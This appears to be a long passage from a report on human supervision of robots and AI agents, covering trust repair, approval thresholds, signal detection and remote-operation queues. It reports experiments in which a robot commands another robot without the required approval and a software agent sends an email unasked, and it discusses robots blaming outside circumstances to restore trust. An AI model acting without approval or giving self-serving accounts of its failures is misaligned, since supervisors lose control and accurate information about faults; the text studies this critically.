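A good explanation helps a supervisor predict where the next failure is likely. A supervisor who knows that the robot misread a worn label can check its plans for the older valves and worry less about the rest. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) reported three studies with students at Cameron University. The students looked at slides of military terrain and said whether a camouflaged soldier was present, with help from an automated aid. They considered the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

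Explaining why a reliable aid errs is useful because it corrects people's overreaction to its errors. But people can know why an aid errs without knowing how often it does, so the same explanation could make them rely on a poor aid.

An apology gives the operator less information than an explanation does. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports that researchers believe apologies work by encouraging forgiveness, whereas explanations work by informing. At most, an apology shows that the robot or its makers have noticed the error. This is useful to know, because a fault has to be noticed before anyone can correct it, but a robot can also apologise for a fault that nobody intends to fix.

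A promise is about future plans, so it seems closer to what the supervisor needs. But its value depends on what the makers have done to back it up, which the supervisor usually cannot see. Promises are also risky, as *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust dropped more sharply after a robot broke a promise than after simpler kinds of repair.

A demonstration gives the supervisor direct evidence of the correction. The makers could send the robot back to the same valves and let the supervisor compare the photographs with the inspection schedule. One good trip shows that the robot can now do that job, but many more are needed to establish a low failure rate. A robot that fails on one trip in 20 has a 36% chance of completing 20 trips in a row without a failure (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36).

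Reducing the robot's authority limits what can go wrong if a plan is bad, for example by making the robot ask again before it climbs any stairs. The supervisor then needs less trust to let it work, but has more decisions to make. The restriction doesn't give the supervisor any information about the quality of the robot's plans.

### Small effects and repeated failures

Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert, of the University of Michigan, combined 22 studies of trust repair by robots, with 3,763 participants. Each study compared at least one response with no response. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that the overall effect was, in Esterwood's words, "so small that it's not practically meaningful". A response could still work well in a particular setting, but the average gives little reason to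 expect much from a well-worded message in a control room.

The effect may be weaker still after repeated failures. In Esterwood and Robert's *Three Strikes and you are out!* (2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes. The researchers tested apologies, explanations, promises and denials, in which the robot rejected the blame. After the third mistake, none of these responses fully restored how trustworthy participants considered the robot.

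That conclusion may be too strong. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Robots Say No* that the next mistake may have come before trust had time to recover. It is also unclear whether trust should have recovered. Someone who has watched a robot fail three times has good evidence that it is unreliable, and an apology does not change that evidence.

The case is different if the makers have fixed the fault. Esterwood, in a release from the University of Michigan, warns that a robot able to do better after a mistake may never get the chance, because people stop using it. He advises that a robot should master the task before anyone tries to repair trust in it. For the platform robot, this would mean fixing the label reader, testing it on old valves, and only then asking the supervisor to approve that kind of trip again.

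### Errors, choices and refusals

A robot can also lose trust through a deliberate choice. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) compared errors with deliberate choices in a simulated military patrol with 44 students. A partner who could detect explosives led each student through a forest or a village. The partner was a virtual soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the other half. On each mission, an explosion went off a few metres ahead, harming no one.

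Each student did two missions and heard a different explanation on each. In one, the partner said its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time, although it knew this put the student in danger. The students rated the partner's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity (whether it was honest and kept to acceptable principles) from 1 to 5. The ratings changed in much the same way for soldier and robot, so the table combines them.

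| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sensor | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Quickest route | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

Ratings of ability, integrity and benevolence all rose after the error explanation. After the choice explanation, ability recovered somewhat, integrity barely changed, and benevolence fell below its level just after the explosion. Every student heard some explanation, so part of the recovery may have come from walking on without another explosion. But that cannot explain why benevolence rose after the error explanation and fell after the choice explanation.

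The students had reason to react differently. Makers can replace a weak sensor, but a partner that puts speed above a person's safety will probably do so again whenever time is short, even with a better sensor. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) found a similar division in a study of human-robot collaboration, where failures of competence mainly reduced trust in the robot's performance and failures of integrity mainly reduced moral trust.

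In an experiment by Webb and colleagues, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot declined to help with a fire because it was evacuating someone, which the players could not see. Half of the players got the message "I'm busy", while the others were told that the robot had to help someone out of the building first. In both groups, the robot came back after 30 seconds and the rest of the game was the same.

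Average trust, on a scale from 1 to 10, fell from 8.1 to 4.3 without an explanation for the refusal and from 8.0 to 4.7 with one. By the end of the game, it had returned to 6.2 without the explanation and 7.9 with it. The explanation therefore made little difference to trust at the moment of refusal but a much larger one later, perhaps because players needed to see the robot return before they believed the explanation.

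A longer questionnaire, given before and after the game, supports this less strongly. Scores fell by 6.4 points without the reason and by 5.8 with it. Webb and colleagues note that only the first fall was statistically significant, but the two are nearly the same size. "I'm busy" is also a curt answer, and a politer one without a reason might have damaged trust less.

### When a robot acts without approval

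The robots in these two experiments made an unwelcome choice or were slow to obey. Neither made a decision reserved for the supervisor, which would threaten an approval arrangement more directly. In a review of trust repair, Esterwood and Robert (2022) listed a robot "acting in direct conflict with a human's desires" among the violations that researchers had not explicitly examined.

Kroon's (2025) master's thesis in computer science at Delft University of Technology, *Put Words into Action*, tested a case of this kind. According to Kroon, earlier studies had looked at promises made after a failure but not at whether the machine kept them. Thirty people, all from Kroon's own social network, led a simulated search-and-rescue mission with two robots. RescueBot explored by itself but had to ask the participant before using HelperBot, which followed the participant's orders.

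About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot ordered HelperBot to assist it without asking. Kroon chose an action that still served the mission, so that participants would object to the lost control and not to a bad result. RescueBot then promised to do better. For half of the participants, its authority was also reduced. RescueBot began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and a new button let the participant forbid it to call on HelperBot at all.

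Participants answered a 14-question trust survey before the breach, just after it and at the end. The average score fell from 66.3 to 60.2 and then to 58.8 in the promise group, and from 63.8 to 61.7 and then to 55.1 in the group that also got the reduction in authority. Trust kept falling in both groups after the attempted repair. It fell further with the reduction in authority, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.15).

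The experiment cannot show whether the promise helped, because every participant received one. Trust may also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the breach. The simulation slowed as the mission went on, from about a tenth of a second per step to more than a second, and several participants complained about slow robots. Others lost contact with a robot because it was still waiting for an answer to a chat question they had missed.

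Not every participant experienced a breach. One wrote that the robots "acted and performed 100% on my decisions". Another felt that control "could be taken from me at any time", while a third was content without full control as long as the robots kept reporting what they were doing. With reactions this mixed, a study with 15 people per group can detect only a large effect.

Kroon suggests that the button may have reminded people of the breach and given them more to do. The first idea is plausible, but the evidence for the second is poor. Reported workload did not differ significantly between the groups, and among people with the button, those who reported more work lost less trust.

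How participants used the button may be more informative than their trust scores. Of the 15 who had it, nine used it to forbid the cooperation. By the end of the mission, five of those nine had allowed the cooperation again and four had not. They could keep working with RescueBot without first deciding that they trusted it, and could return its authority when they saw fit. Measured by trust scores, this is a failed repair if the participant remains wary, although wariness seems sensible when a robot has just ignored a rule.

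### Whether one remedy suits both

After a failure of competence, the supervisor needs to know when the robot is likely to fail again and whether its makers have fixed the cause. An explanation and a demonstration can show this. Temporarily reducing the robot's authority can also help. For example, the robot might have to submit each stop on its route for separate approval until it has photographed enough old valves correctly.

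After a robot exceeds its authority, the supervisor needs to know whether it will wait for an answer next time. A record of sound plans doesn't show this, even if RescueBot may well have been right that it needed HelperBot. Forty successful trips provide little evidence either if the robot never had a reason to act early. An explanation can even reduce trust further. "I didn't ask because it saved time" may be true and show good judgment about time, but it also suggests that the robot will skip the question again when time is short.

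A promise is weak because the supervisor must rely on the same robot that ignored the previous arrangement. A restriction that the robot cannot override works better. For example, HelperBot's own software could reject any order that lacks the participant's approval. The makers could demonstrate this by having RescueBot send an unapproved order and showing that HelperBot stays where it is.

The two kinds of failure can also have the same cause. If a programming error made RescueBot treat an unanswered question as a yes, correcting the error fixes the breach. The supervisor cannot tell from the behaviour alone whether a programming error caused the breach, which is a reason to restrict the robot first and investigate afterwards.

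Findings conflict on which message works best after which kind of failure. Kox and colleagues cite some studies in which apologies worked better after failures of ability and denials worked better after failures of integrity, and others with the opposite result. Even consistent findings would show only which message restores more trust.

### When restored trust is a mistake

Raising trust after a failure helps only if trust had fallen too low or the system has improved. Suppose that after a failure the supervisor expects 80% of the robot's routes to be sound, and an apology raises this to 90%. If 95% of the routes are in fact sound, the apology has made the supervisor's estimate more accurate. If only 70% are, the supervisor already trusted the robot too much, and the apology has doubled the error.

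The level of trust before the failure is a poor target because the supervisor may have been overtrusting the robot until the failure corrected it. Webb and colleagues suggest aiming for trust that is "good enough" for the team to keep working, partly because fully restoring trust could lead to overtrust. In their game, the explanation was accurate and the robot had acted properly, so the players who regained trust were probably right to do so.

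A less reassuring finding by Kox and colleagues involved a weak sensor. The robot told the students that its sensor could not detect some explosives, and did not say that anyone had fixed it. Their rating of the robot's ability still rose from 2.4 to 3.0, but remained a full point below its level before the explosion. Kox and colleagues had expected the admission to keep the rating low. They suggest that it sounded like an apology, or that students blamed the sensor and not the robot, as some did in their written answers. Blaming the equipment makes sense with a human soldier, who can be skilled but badly equipped, but a person following the robot depends on both the robot and its sensor.

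The risk grows if designers choose messages by their effect on trust. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several reasons. Blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and admitting a failure of integrity restored the least. A maker who wanted high ratings would have the robot blame outside circumstances every time, and its supervisors would stop learning which failures were the robot's fault.

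Newer work still measures success by how much trust is recovered. In *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology on Human's Trust*, Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) plan an online experiment in which a simulated warehouse robot makes a minor or a serious error and then gives a plain or a humorous apology. They expect humour to restore more trust than a plain apology after minor errors, but to lose this advantage or backfire after serious ones. The supervisor learns nothing about the robot's next plan from a joke, so if the trust it restores turns out to be warranted, that will be luck.

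A better test would vary the robot as well as the message, with half of the participants working with a robot whose makers had fixed its fault and half with one that still had it. A helpful response would raise trust in the fixed robot and leave people wary of the other. An identical apology from both robots could not produce that difference, but a demonstration on the failed task might.

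## From trust to approval or refusal

Whether a supervisor should approve or refuse the next plan depends on how much they currently trust the system, how much harm a mistake or a refusal would do, and whether they can check the plan first. Decision theory, the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain, shows how to combine these factors.

### The approval threshold

Let *p* be the supervisor's belief, from 0 to 1, that the plan on the screen is sound. The supervisor bases *p* on their general trust in the robot, then adjusts it for the details of the plan. The same supervisor might put *p* at 0.97 for a routine trip and at 0.6 for a trip across a deck where people are working.

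Suppose a sound plan is worth 10 if the robot carries it out, a faulty one costs 190, and a refusal costs nothing. The average value of approving without reading is then

10*p* − 190(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 190

Refusal is worth 0, so approval is better when 200*p* exceeds 190, or *p* > 0.95. At 0.95, there are 19 sound plans for each faulty one, and their total gain of 190 equals the loss from the faulty one. A supervisor who believes that 90% of plans are sound should therefore refuse, despite trusting the robot a good deal.

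In practice, refusal is seldom free. If refusing a plan means sending out a crew at a cost of 20, approval only needs an expected value above −20, and the threshold falls to 170/200 = 0.85. Supervisors can therefore approve a plan they seriously doubt without overtrusting the robot.

### Reading the plan first

Now suppose the supervisor can read the plan before answering. Reading costs 1 in time, finds 60% of faulty plans and never leads the supervisor to reject a sound one. The supervisor refuses if a fault turns up and otherwise approves. A faulty plan still gets through 40% of the time, so the average value of reading is

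10*p* − 0.4 × 190 × (1 − *p*) − 1 = 86*p* − 77

Reading a plan is better than refusing it unread when the expected value of reading is above zero, which requires *p* > 77/86, or about 0.895. Reading is better than approving unread when the expected benefit of catching faults outweighs the time spent reading, which is valued at 1. That benefit is 0.6 × 190 × (1 − *p*), or 114(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 when *p* < 113/114, or about 0.991.

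The supervisor should therefore refuse unread below 0.895, read between 0.895 and 0.991, and approve unread above 0.991.

| Belief that the plan is sound | Value of approving unread | Value of reading first | Value of refusing | Best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | −20 | −3.9 | 0 | Refuse unread |
| 0.92 | −6 | 2.1 | 0 | Read |
| 0.97 | 4 | 6.4 | 0 | Read |
| 0.995 | 9 | 8.6 | 0 | Approve unread |

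A supervisor can have good reason to refuse a plan without reading it. If the supervisor's belief that the plan is sound starts at 0.85 and reading finds no fault, the belief rises only to 0.85/(0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15), or about 0.93. That is still below the 0.95 needed for approval, so the supervisor would refuse whatever the reading found. If reading found 95% of faults instead of 60%, it would be worthwhile from a starting belief of about 0.54 upwards. Making faults easier to see therefore helps most with supervisors whose trust is low, because they would otherwise refuse plans without reading them.

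Doctors have used the same reasoning for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, derived two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats without further testing above the upper one, and between the two, tests the patient and uses the result to decide whether to treat.

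Poor calibration matters when it puts the supervisor's estimate on the wrong side of a boundary. Suppose 97% of the robot's plans are sound. A supervisor who puts the figure at 0.92 loses nothing, because they read each plan, just as a perfectly calibrated supervisor would. One who puts it at 0.995 is closer to the truth but approves plans unread, and gets an average of 4 per plan instead of 6.4. One who puts it at 0.87 refuses every plan and gets nothing. A single failure can lower a supervisor's estimate enough to make them refuse every plan, as in the earlier Beta-model example, where it fell from 0.95 to 0.76.

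The boundaries depend on how much is lost if a plan is faulty. Suppose the loss is only 10, because the robot is photographing valves beside its dock and can repeat the trip. If the supervisor cannot read the plan, approval is then better than refusal when their belief is above 0.5. If they can read it, they should refuse it unread below 5/14 (about 0.36), read it between 5/14 and 5/6 (about 0.83), and approve it unread above 5/6. A supervisor with a belief of 0.9 would therefore approve this plan unread but read the one with the larger potential loss.

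This calculation assumes that the supervisor knows the downsides of each choice and reads every plan equally well, but supervisors tend to read less carefully when most plans are sound. Few supervisors actually make the calculation, so it is more useful for judging their decisions than for describing how they reach them.

### How refusal cuts off evidence

A supervisor who refuses a plan cannot learn from its outcome, and one who refuses it unread also does not see how the robot would have done the job. Once trust drops below the lower boundary, the supervisor therefore stops collecting the evidence that could raise it again.

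Lee and See describe the same loop and note that it is stronger for some machines than for others. An operator can watch a system that highlights possible targets without acting on what it highlights, but can observe an automatic pump controller only by letting it run the pump. They suggest this is one reason operators' trust did not fully recover when the automation improved in Lee and Moray's plant experiments.

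Gao and Lee (2006), in *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation*, put the loop into equations. While the operator can see how the machine performs,

new belief = old belief + *b*₁ × (true capability − old belief)

and while the operator cannot,

new belief = old belief + *b*₀ × (initial belief − old belief)

Here *b*₁ is how clearly the interface shows what the machine can do, and *b*₀ is how strongly people fall back on their first impression. For a machine like the pump controller, the first equation applies only while the machine is in use.

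Suppose again that 97% of the robot's plans are sound, and set both *b*₁ and *b*₀ at 0.1. A supervisor whose trust starts at 0.92 reads the plans, approves most of them, and reaches about 0.95 after ten plans. A supervisor who starts only 0.07 lower, at 0.85, refuses every plan without reading it, so their trust stays at 0.85. Lee and See suspect that this kind of feedback helps explain why people's trust in the same machine varies so much.

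Under the second equation, a supervisor's belief can also recover without new evidence, whether or not the robot has been repaired. If the belief started at 0.92 and a failure has cut it to 0.80, it drifts back above 0.895 after 15 refusals, and the supervisor starts reading plans again.

Approving plans differs from running a pump because the plan appears on the screen even if the robot never moves. A supervisor who reads plans before refusing them can therefore learn whether the robot plans well, though not whether it can climb the stairs. The three-way calculation leaves out this benefit because it considers one plan at a time. At a belief of 0.88, a supervisor who reads a plan and approves it if nothing looks wrong expects to do 1.32 worse than by refusing, which is a small loss if hundreds of plans are still to come. Lee and See mention operators who similarly and knowingly accept worse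 performance for a while to find out how a system behaves.

### Trust against self-confidence

In many experiments, and in some real control rooms, refusing the machine means doing the job by hand. The operator then has to compare two imperfect ways of getting it done. Let *q* be the operator's belief that they would do the job properly themselves, and let the effort cost *e*. If success and failure have the same consequences either way, doing it by hand is worth 200*q* − 190 − *e*. Letting the machine do it unread is better when

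*p* > *q* − *e*/200

So the 0.95 threshold disappears, and the decision depends on whether the operator trusts the machine more than themselves, with some allowance for effort. If the effort is valued at 4, the allowance is 4/200 = 0.02, so the operator should hand over the job even when they think the machine is up to 0.02 less likely to succeed than they are. For the less serious fault, the divisor is 20 and the allowance grows to 0.2. Higher stakes therefore push operators who think they are slightly better than the machine toward doing the work themselves.

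Lee and Moray's operators behaved broadly like this, leaning toward manual control when their self-confidence was high and their trust in the automation was low, and toward automatic control when the reverse was true. In his thesis, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee reports that a model based on trust, self-confidence and each operator's individual bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variance in the use of three automatic controllers. The biases corresponded to the operators' general attitudes toward automation, so part of the model's fit came from how much each operator already liked automation. His operators, like Muir and Moray's, monitored the automation more when they trusted it less, which fits the move from approving plans unread to reading them.

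Self-confidence can be as badly calibrated as trust. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system, although the system copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more when drivers were in a familiar city and confident of finding their own way. That response is easier to defend, because drivers who know the streets lose little by ignoring the aid.

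People may also stay with their current choice after the comparison has changed. In Gao and Lee's model, the operator's preference for automatic or manual control builds up gradually, and the operator switches only when that preference passes a threshold. This could be why some of Lee and Moray's operators stayed with manual control through a catastrophic failure.

A supervisor on shore usually cannot do the robot's job by hand, so the self-confidence that matters is confidence in spotting faulty plans. Someone who believes they catch 95% of faults will think it worthwhile to read a plan with a *p* of only 0.6 and approve it if nothing looks wrong. If they really catch 60%, they lose an average of 25.4 on each such plan, even if their trust in the robot is accurate.

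### How sound a plan has to look

After reading a plan, the supervisor usually has some degree of suspicion rather than certainty, perhaps about a battery forecast that looks a little high, and has to decide how much suspicion is enough to refuse. Signal detection theory, a standard account of yes-or-no judgments under uncertainty, separates this decision into two parts. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is how well the supervisor can tell sound plans from faulty ones. The criterion, *c*, is how sound a plan has to look before the supervisor approves it. Training or a clearer display might improve sensitivity, while trust and stakes should affect the criterion.

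With the original costs and free refusal, the supervisor should approve if their belief that the plan is sound exceeds 0.95 after reading it, which means odds above 19 to 1. Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading as the odds before reading multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the supervisor's impression is with a sound plan than with a faulty one. A supervisor who starts at 0.90 has odds of 9 to 1 and needs a ratio above 19/9, or about 2.1, so the plan has to look distinctly good. One who starts at 0.99 has odds of 99 to 1 and needs a ratio above only about 0.19, so they should approve unless their impression is more than five times likelier with a faulty plan than with a sound one.

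The table shows the results for a supervisor with a *d′* of 1.5, under the usual assumption that impressions of sound and faulty plans form two bell curves of equal width.

| Belief before reading | Sound plans approved | Faulty plans approved | Faulty approvals per 1,000 plans, if the belief is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 60% | 11% | 11 |
| 0.97 | 87% | 35% | 10 |
| 0.99 | 97% | 64% | 6 |

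The supervisor is equally able to tell sound plans from faulty ones in every row. Approving nearly two-thirds of the faulty plans is the best policy when only one plan in 100 is faulty, because a stricter supervisor would reject too many sound ones. The policy becomes dangerous if the supervisor's belief is wrong. A supervisor who believes that 99% of plans are sound when only 90% are will approve about 64 faulty plans for every 1,000 reviewed.

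The earlier calculation has a weak point in its assumption that reading always catches 60% of faults. Mungan makes the equivalent criticism of the medical thresholds in *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making*. Many tests give a graded result, and the best cutoff depends on how likely the disease was before the test. Treating such a test as having fixed accuracy leads doctors to test too little. By the same argument, reading is probably worthwhile over a wider range than 0.895 to 0.991 for supervisors who adjust how suspicious they are.

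There is little evidence on whether people shift their criterion as the theory recommends. In *Knowing When to Pass*, participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, and their pay depended on how well they did. Some had a highly reliable AI adviser, some had a less reliable one, and others were in a control group. The highly reliable adviser improved participants' sensitivity, meaning they got better at telling good bets from bad ones, but it did not affect their criterion, so they were no more willing to bet.

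This does not quite test the prediction about trust. Participants had no obvious reason to bet more often with a better adviser, because it did not make the team more likely to win, whereas operators have reason to approve more plans from a better planning robot, since each plan is more likely to be sound. To test the prediction, researchers would have to change the share of sound plans while keeping faults equally easy to see.

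### Experiments that changed the stakes

The students who supervised the shelf robot in Mangalindan and Srivastava's experiment had explicit rewards. If a student let the robot continue, the team gained 3 points when the robot succeeded and lost 4 when it failed. If the student interrupted, the team got nothing. Letting the robot continue therefore gained points on average if its success rate was above 4/7, or about 57%. The robot succeeded on 75% of its hard attempts and 96% of its easy ones, so a student who knew those rates had no general reason to interrupt either kind.

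The students did interrupt the robot on hard tasks, and more often when their trust was low. Mangalindan and Srivastava fitted a curve for the probability that a student would let the robot continue. With typical performance on the ball-tracking task, the fitted probability on a hard task falls gradually from 90% when trust is 7.4 to 82% when it is 4. On an easy task, it is about 99% at either level. The students could also watch the robot on camera, and some may have stepped in because they saw it heading for an obstacle.

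On hard tasks, a one-point change in the student's involvement in the tracking game had twice the effect of a one-point change in trust. Students who were doing well at the game were more likely to leave the robot alone, perhaps because they were not watching it. The model was fitted to data from only 11 people, so the exact figures are uncertain.

In *Evaluating factors that affect trust calibration*, Shaw (2022) varied how much money participants could lose. Thirty participants each received $50 before a seven-minute air-defence simulation. In half of the design, they risked losing $10 if they scored below a set standard, and in the other half they risked losing $40. Each participant commanded four drones in one zone while an autonomous teammate commanded four in another. Participants could also enter the teammate's zone and destroy enemies there.

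The scoring discouraged unnecessary intervention. A red enemy in the teammate's zone was worth 50 points if the teammate destroyed it, 30 if the participant did, and minus 30 if it reached the no-fly area. Even if the participant was certain to destroy it, leaving it to the teammate gave a higher expected score when the teammate's chance of success exceeded 75%. The same threshold applied to the lower-value orange enemies.

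Participants with $40 at risk intervened more and let fewer enemies through, but did not score significantly higher. Both can be true because destroying an enemy in the teammate's zone earned fewer points. Shaw concludes that when the stakes are high, people may rely too little on automation and give themselves extra work. The report gives no test statistics for these results, so it is hard to judge how reliable the differences are.

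Shaw also treats intervention as a measure of trust, and so interprets the result as lower trust under high risk. But people could have intervened more without trusting the teammate less. The money depended on reaching a set score, and someone afraid of losing $40 might prefer a safe 30 points to a gamble on 50, even if they expected the teammate to succeed. Trust ratings from both groups would help separate the two explanations, but the report does not give any for this experiment.

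Higher stakes can also improve how people use a machine. *Raising the Stakes* (2024) put people under performance pressure to make a low-stakes task feel more important, and found that their decisions with AI advice improved. The threshold model is consistent with both this result and Shaw's. Under the model, when a fault would do more harm, some people who would have approved a plan without reading it would start reading, which improves their decisions. Others who would have let the machine proceed would start refusing or taking over, which loses the benefit of a good machine if they had trusted it too little.

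### A study of students and a software agent

The stakes depend partly on whether anyone can undo a mistake. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) asked 20 students to do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source software agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5, among other things, how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

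| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a course | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

For the email, trust was about 0.8 points below the average for the other tasks, and the wish to approve was about 2 points above its own average for those tasks. A student can ignore a poor recommendation or rewrite a schedule, but cannot take back an email that a professor has received. The larger difference in the wish to approve suggests that irreversibility matters apart from trust, as the threshold calculation would predict. With a belief of 0.9, it makes sense to let the agent proceed when the loss from a mistake is 10 and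 to read first when it is 190.

Students also considered the email the least successful task, so some may have wanted to approve it because they thought it could have been better. It was also the only task in which the agent did something irreversible. The researchers labelled the submission check irreversible and gave it the highest stakes, but the agent only identified the right file, and the student could check the answer before submitting anything. Students rated this task much like the low-stakes ones. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email also differed in its visibility to another person and its social consequences, and that their design cannot separate these from irreversibility.

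All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without asking. One had told it to send the email and still thought it should have paused, in case there was something to add or leave out. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without a separate go-ahead, even if it did the job well. The threshold calculation does not account for this regret because it treats reading a draft only as a search for faults. A person who reads a draft can also add something the agent could not have known, and may want to make the decision themselves.

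The study had only 20 participants, all computer science undergraduates at one university who were new to agents that act on their behalf. They used a single agent for about 45 minutes. Everyone did the tasks in the same order, with the email second, when some were probably still learning what the agent could do. The documents were invented and the email went to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues argue that people would object more strongly if the consequences were real, which is plausible but untested.

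The students also never approved or refused anything. This version of OpenClaw sent the email without offering a preview, and they gave their ratings afterwards. The 4.65 rating therefore measures how much they wanted a permission prompt, but a person who insists on being asked may still click yes without reading the draft.

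## Distance, delay and many machines per supervisor

A supervisor standing beside the inspection robot could see oil on the stairs, hear a motor straining and press a stop button. A supervisor on shore has to judge plans using only what the robot's sensors and data link deliver, learns the results later, and may be unable to stop a plan once it is under way. Remote work also lets one person supervise many machines, which then have to wait for that person to review their plans.

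### What distance removes

A remote supervisor cannot perceive the site directly. Nearly everything on the screen comes from the machine whose plan they are checking, so one fault can affect both the plan and the supervisor's check of it. If the robot's lens is dirty and its planner misses a patch of oil, a supervisor looking through the same lens will probably miss it too. A call to someone on the deck might reveal the oil, but reading the plan more carefully would not.

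Feedback also arrives late and incomplete. A supervisor who learns after two weeks that the robot has been photographing the wrong valves has approved two weeks of plans on outdated trust. Limited telemetry (the measurements a machine sends back) makes failures harder to interpret. If it shows only that the robot abandoned its trip, the supervisor cannot tell whether the plan was bad or a door was locked, and so has no good basis for trusting the next plan more or less.

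The ability to stop a plan makes approval provisional. In the earlier example, a sound plan gains 10 and a faulty one loses 190. If the supervisor can neither read the plan first nor stop it later, approval makes sense only when they put the probability that it is sound above 0.95. If they could watch the robot and stop half of all faulty plans before they did harm, the average loss from a faulty plan would fall to 95 and the threshold to 95/105, or about 0.905. A supervisor who loses the ability to stop plans therefore has reason to demand more confidence before approving them, even though the robot is no worse.

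A stop button becomes less useful as the delay grows. The robotaxi company Waymo reports a median one-way delay between its cars and its remote staff of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 for those abroad. A car at 50 km/h covers about 3.5 metres in 250 milliseconds, and the person then needs time to understand the scene and respond. Remote staff therefore can't reliably brake for a child, so the car has to do it alone. The delay matters much less when they are answering a query from a stationary car.

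*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on seven American companies, cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no equivalent limit for remote assistance, in which a person advises a car that drives itself. The companies that answered reported average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds, and one reported a worst case of 500.

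Once engineers have sent a plan to a Mars rover, a stop command from Earth is almost useless, and only the rover's own software can stop it in time. A signal takes about twenty minutes to arrive, according to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*. *NASA's Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which runs Perseverance, describes a 246-metre drive that took two and a half hours. At that average speed, the rover would cover about 65 metres in the forty minutes it takes for an image to reach Earth and a command to return.

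### How requests form a queue

Delays on Earth often come from the supervisor's workload rather than the data link. Suppose that, on average, each machine works for an hour before requesting approval and the supervisor takes two minutes to handle a request. Each machine then needs two minutes of attention in every 62. If the machines took turns perfectly, one supervisor could serve 31 of them with no waiting.

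Real requests bunch together. Sometimes three arrive at once and sometimes none arrives for ten minutes, and the supervisor cannot save up the idle time for later. Let *N* be the number of machines, *w* the average time a machine works between requests, *h* the average handling time and *B* the share of time the supervisor is busy. The supervisor finishes *B*/*h* requests a minute, so each machine gets an answer every *N* × *h*/*B* minutes. Subtracting the time it spends working and the time the supervisor spends on its request leaves the wait:

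average wait = *N* × *h*/*B* − *w* − *h*

A standard model from queueing theory, the machine-repair model, supplies *B*. It assumes that working and handling times vary at random and that a waiting machine makes no new requests. In the model,

1/(1 − *B*) = the sum, for *k* from 0 to *N*, of *N*!/(*N* − *k*)! × (*h*/*w*)ᵏ

| Machines | Supervisor busy | Average wait before the supervisor starts | Share of time each machine stands still |
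|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 0.8 minutes | 4% |
| 20 | 62% | 2.5 minutes | 7% |
| 30 | 87% | 7.2 minutes | 13% |
| 40 | 99% | 19 minutes | 26% |
| 50 | Almost 100% | 38 minutes | 40% |

The wait grows much faster than the fleet. Increasing the fleet from 20 machines to 30 nearly triples the wait, even though the supervisor still has some free time.

Handling time has an even stronger effect. With 20 machines, the average wait rises from 2.5 minutes to almost 20 if the supervisor takes four minutes per request instead of two. If handling time stays at two minutes but each machine asks after half an hour instead of an hour, the wait rises to about 10 minutes. A supervisor who decides to read plans more carefully can therefore leave much of the fleet waiting.

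When other machines are waiting, the time spent reading a plan delays them all, which changes the approval decision. In the earlier threshold calculation, reading carried a time penalty of 1 and was the best choice for beliefs between 0.895 and 0.991. If the delays raise that penalty to 5, the range shrinks to between 0.942 and 0.956, and above a penalty of 5.7 reading is never the best choice. A supervisor with a belief of 0.97 should therefore read the plan when nothing else is waiting and approve it unread when the queue is long, even though the robot and the supervisor's trust in it are the same in both cases. If nothing is lost while the other machines wait, though, a long queue is no reason to approve the plan unread.

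A sudden burst of requests is worse than steady heavy traffic. If all 20 machines request approval from one supervisor at once, and each request takes two minutes, the average wait is 19 minutes and the last machine waits 38. In large operations, many supervisors share one queue, so somebody is usually free when several requests happen to arrive together. Sharing helps less when a storm or a power cut causes the whole fleet to send requests at once.

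All of this depends on the request rate. Markey's office asked the seven companies how often their remote staff help the vehicles, and all of them refused to say. The hour between requests in the example is an assumption, not an estimate for any real fleet.

### Watching several machines

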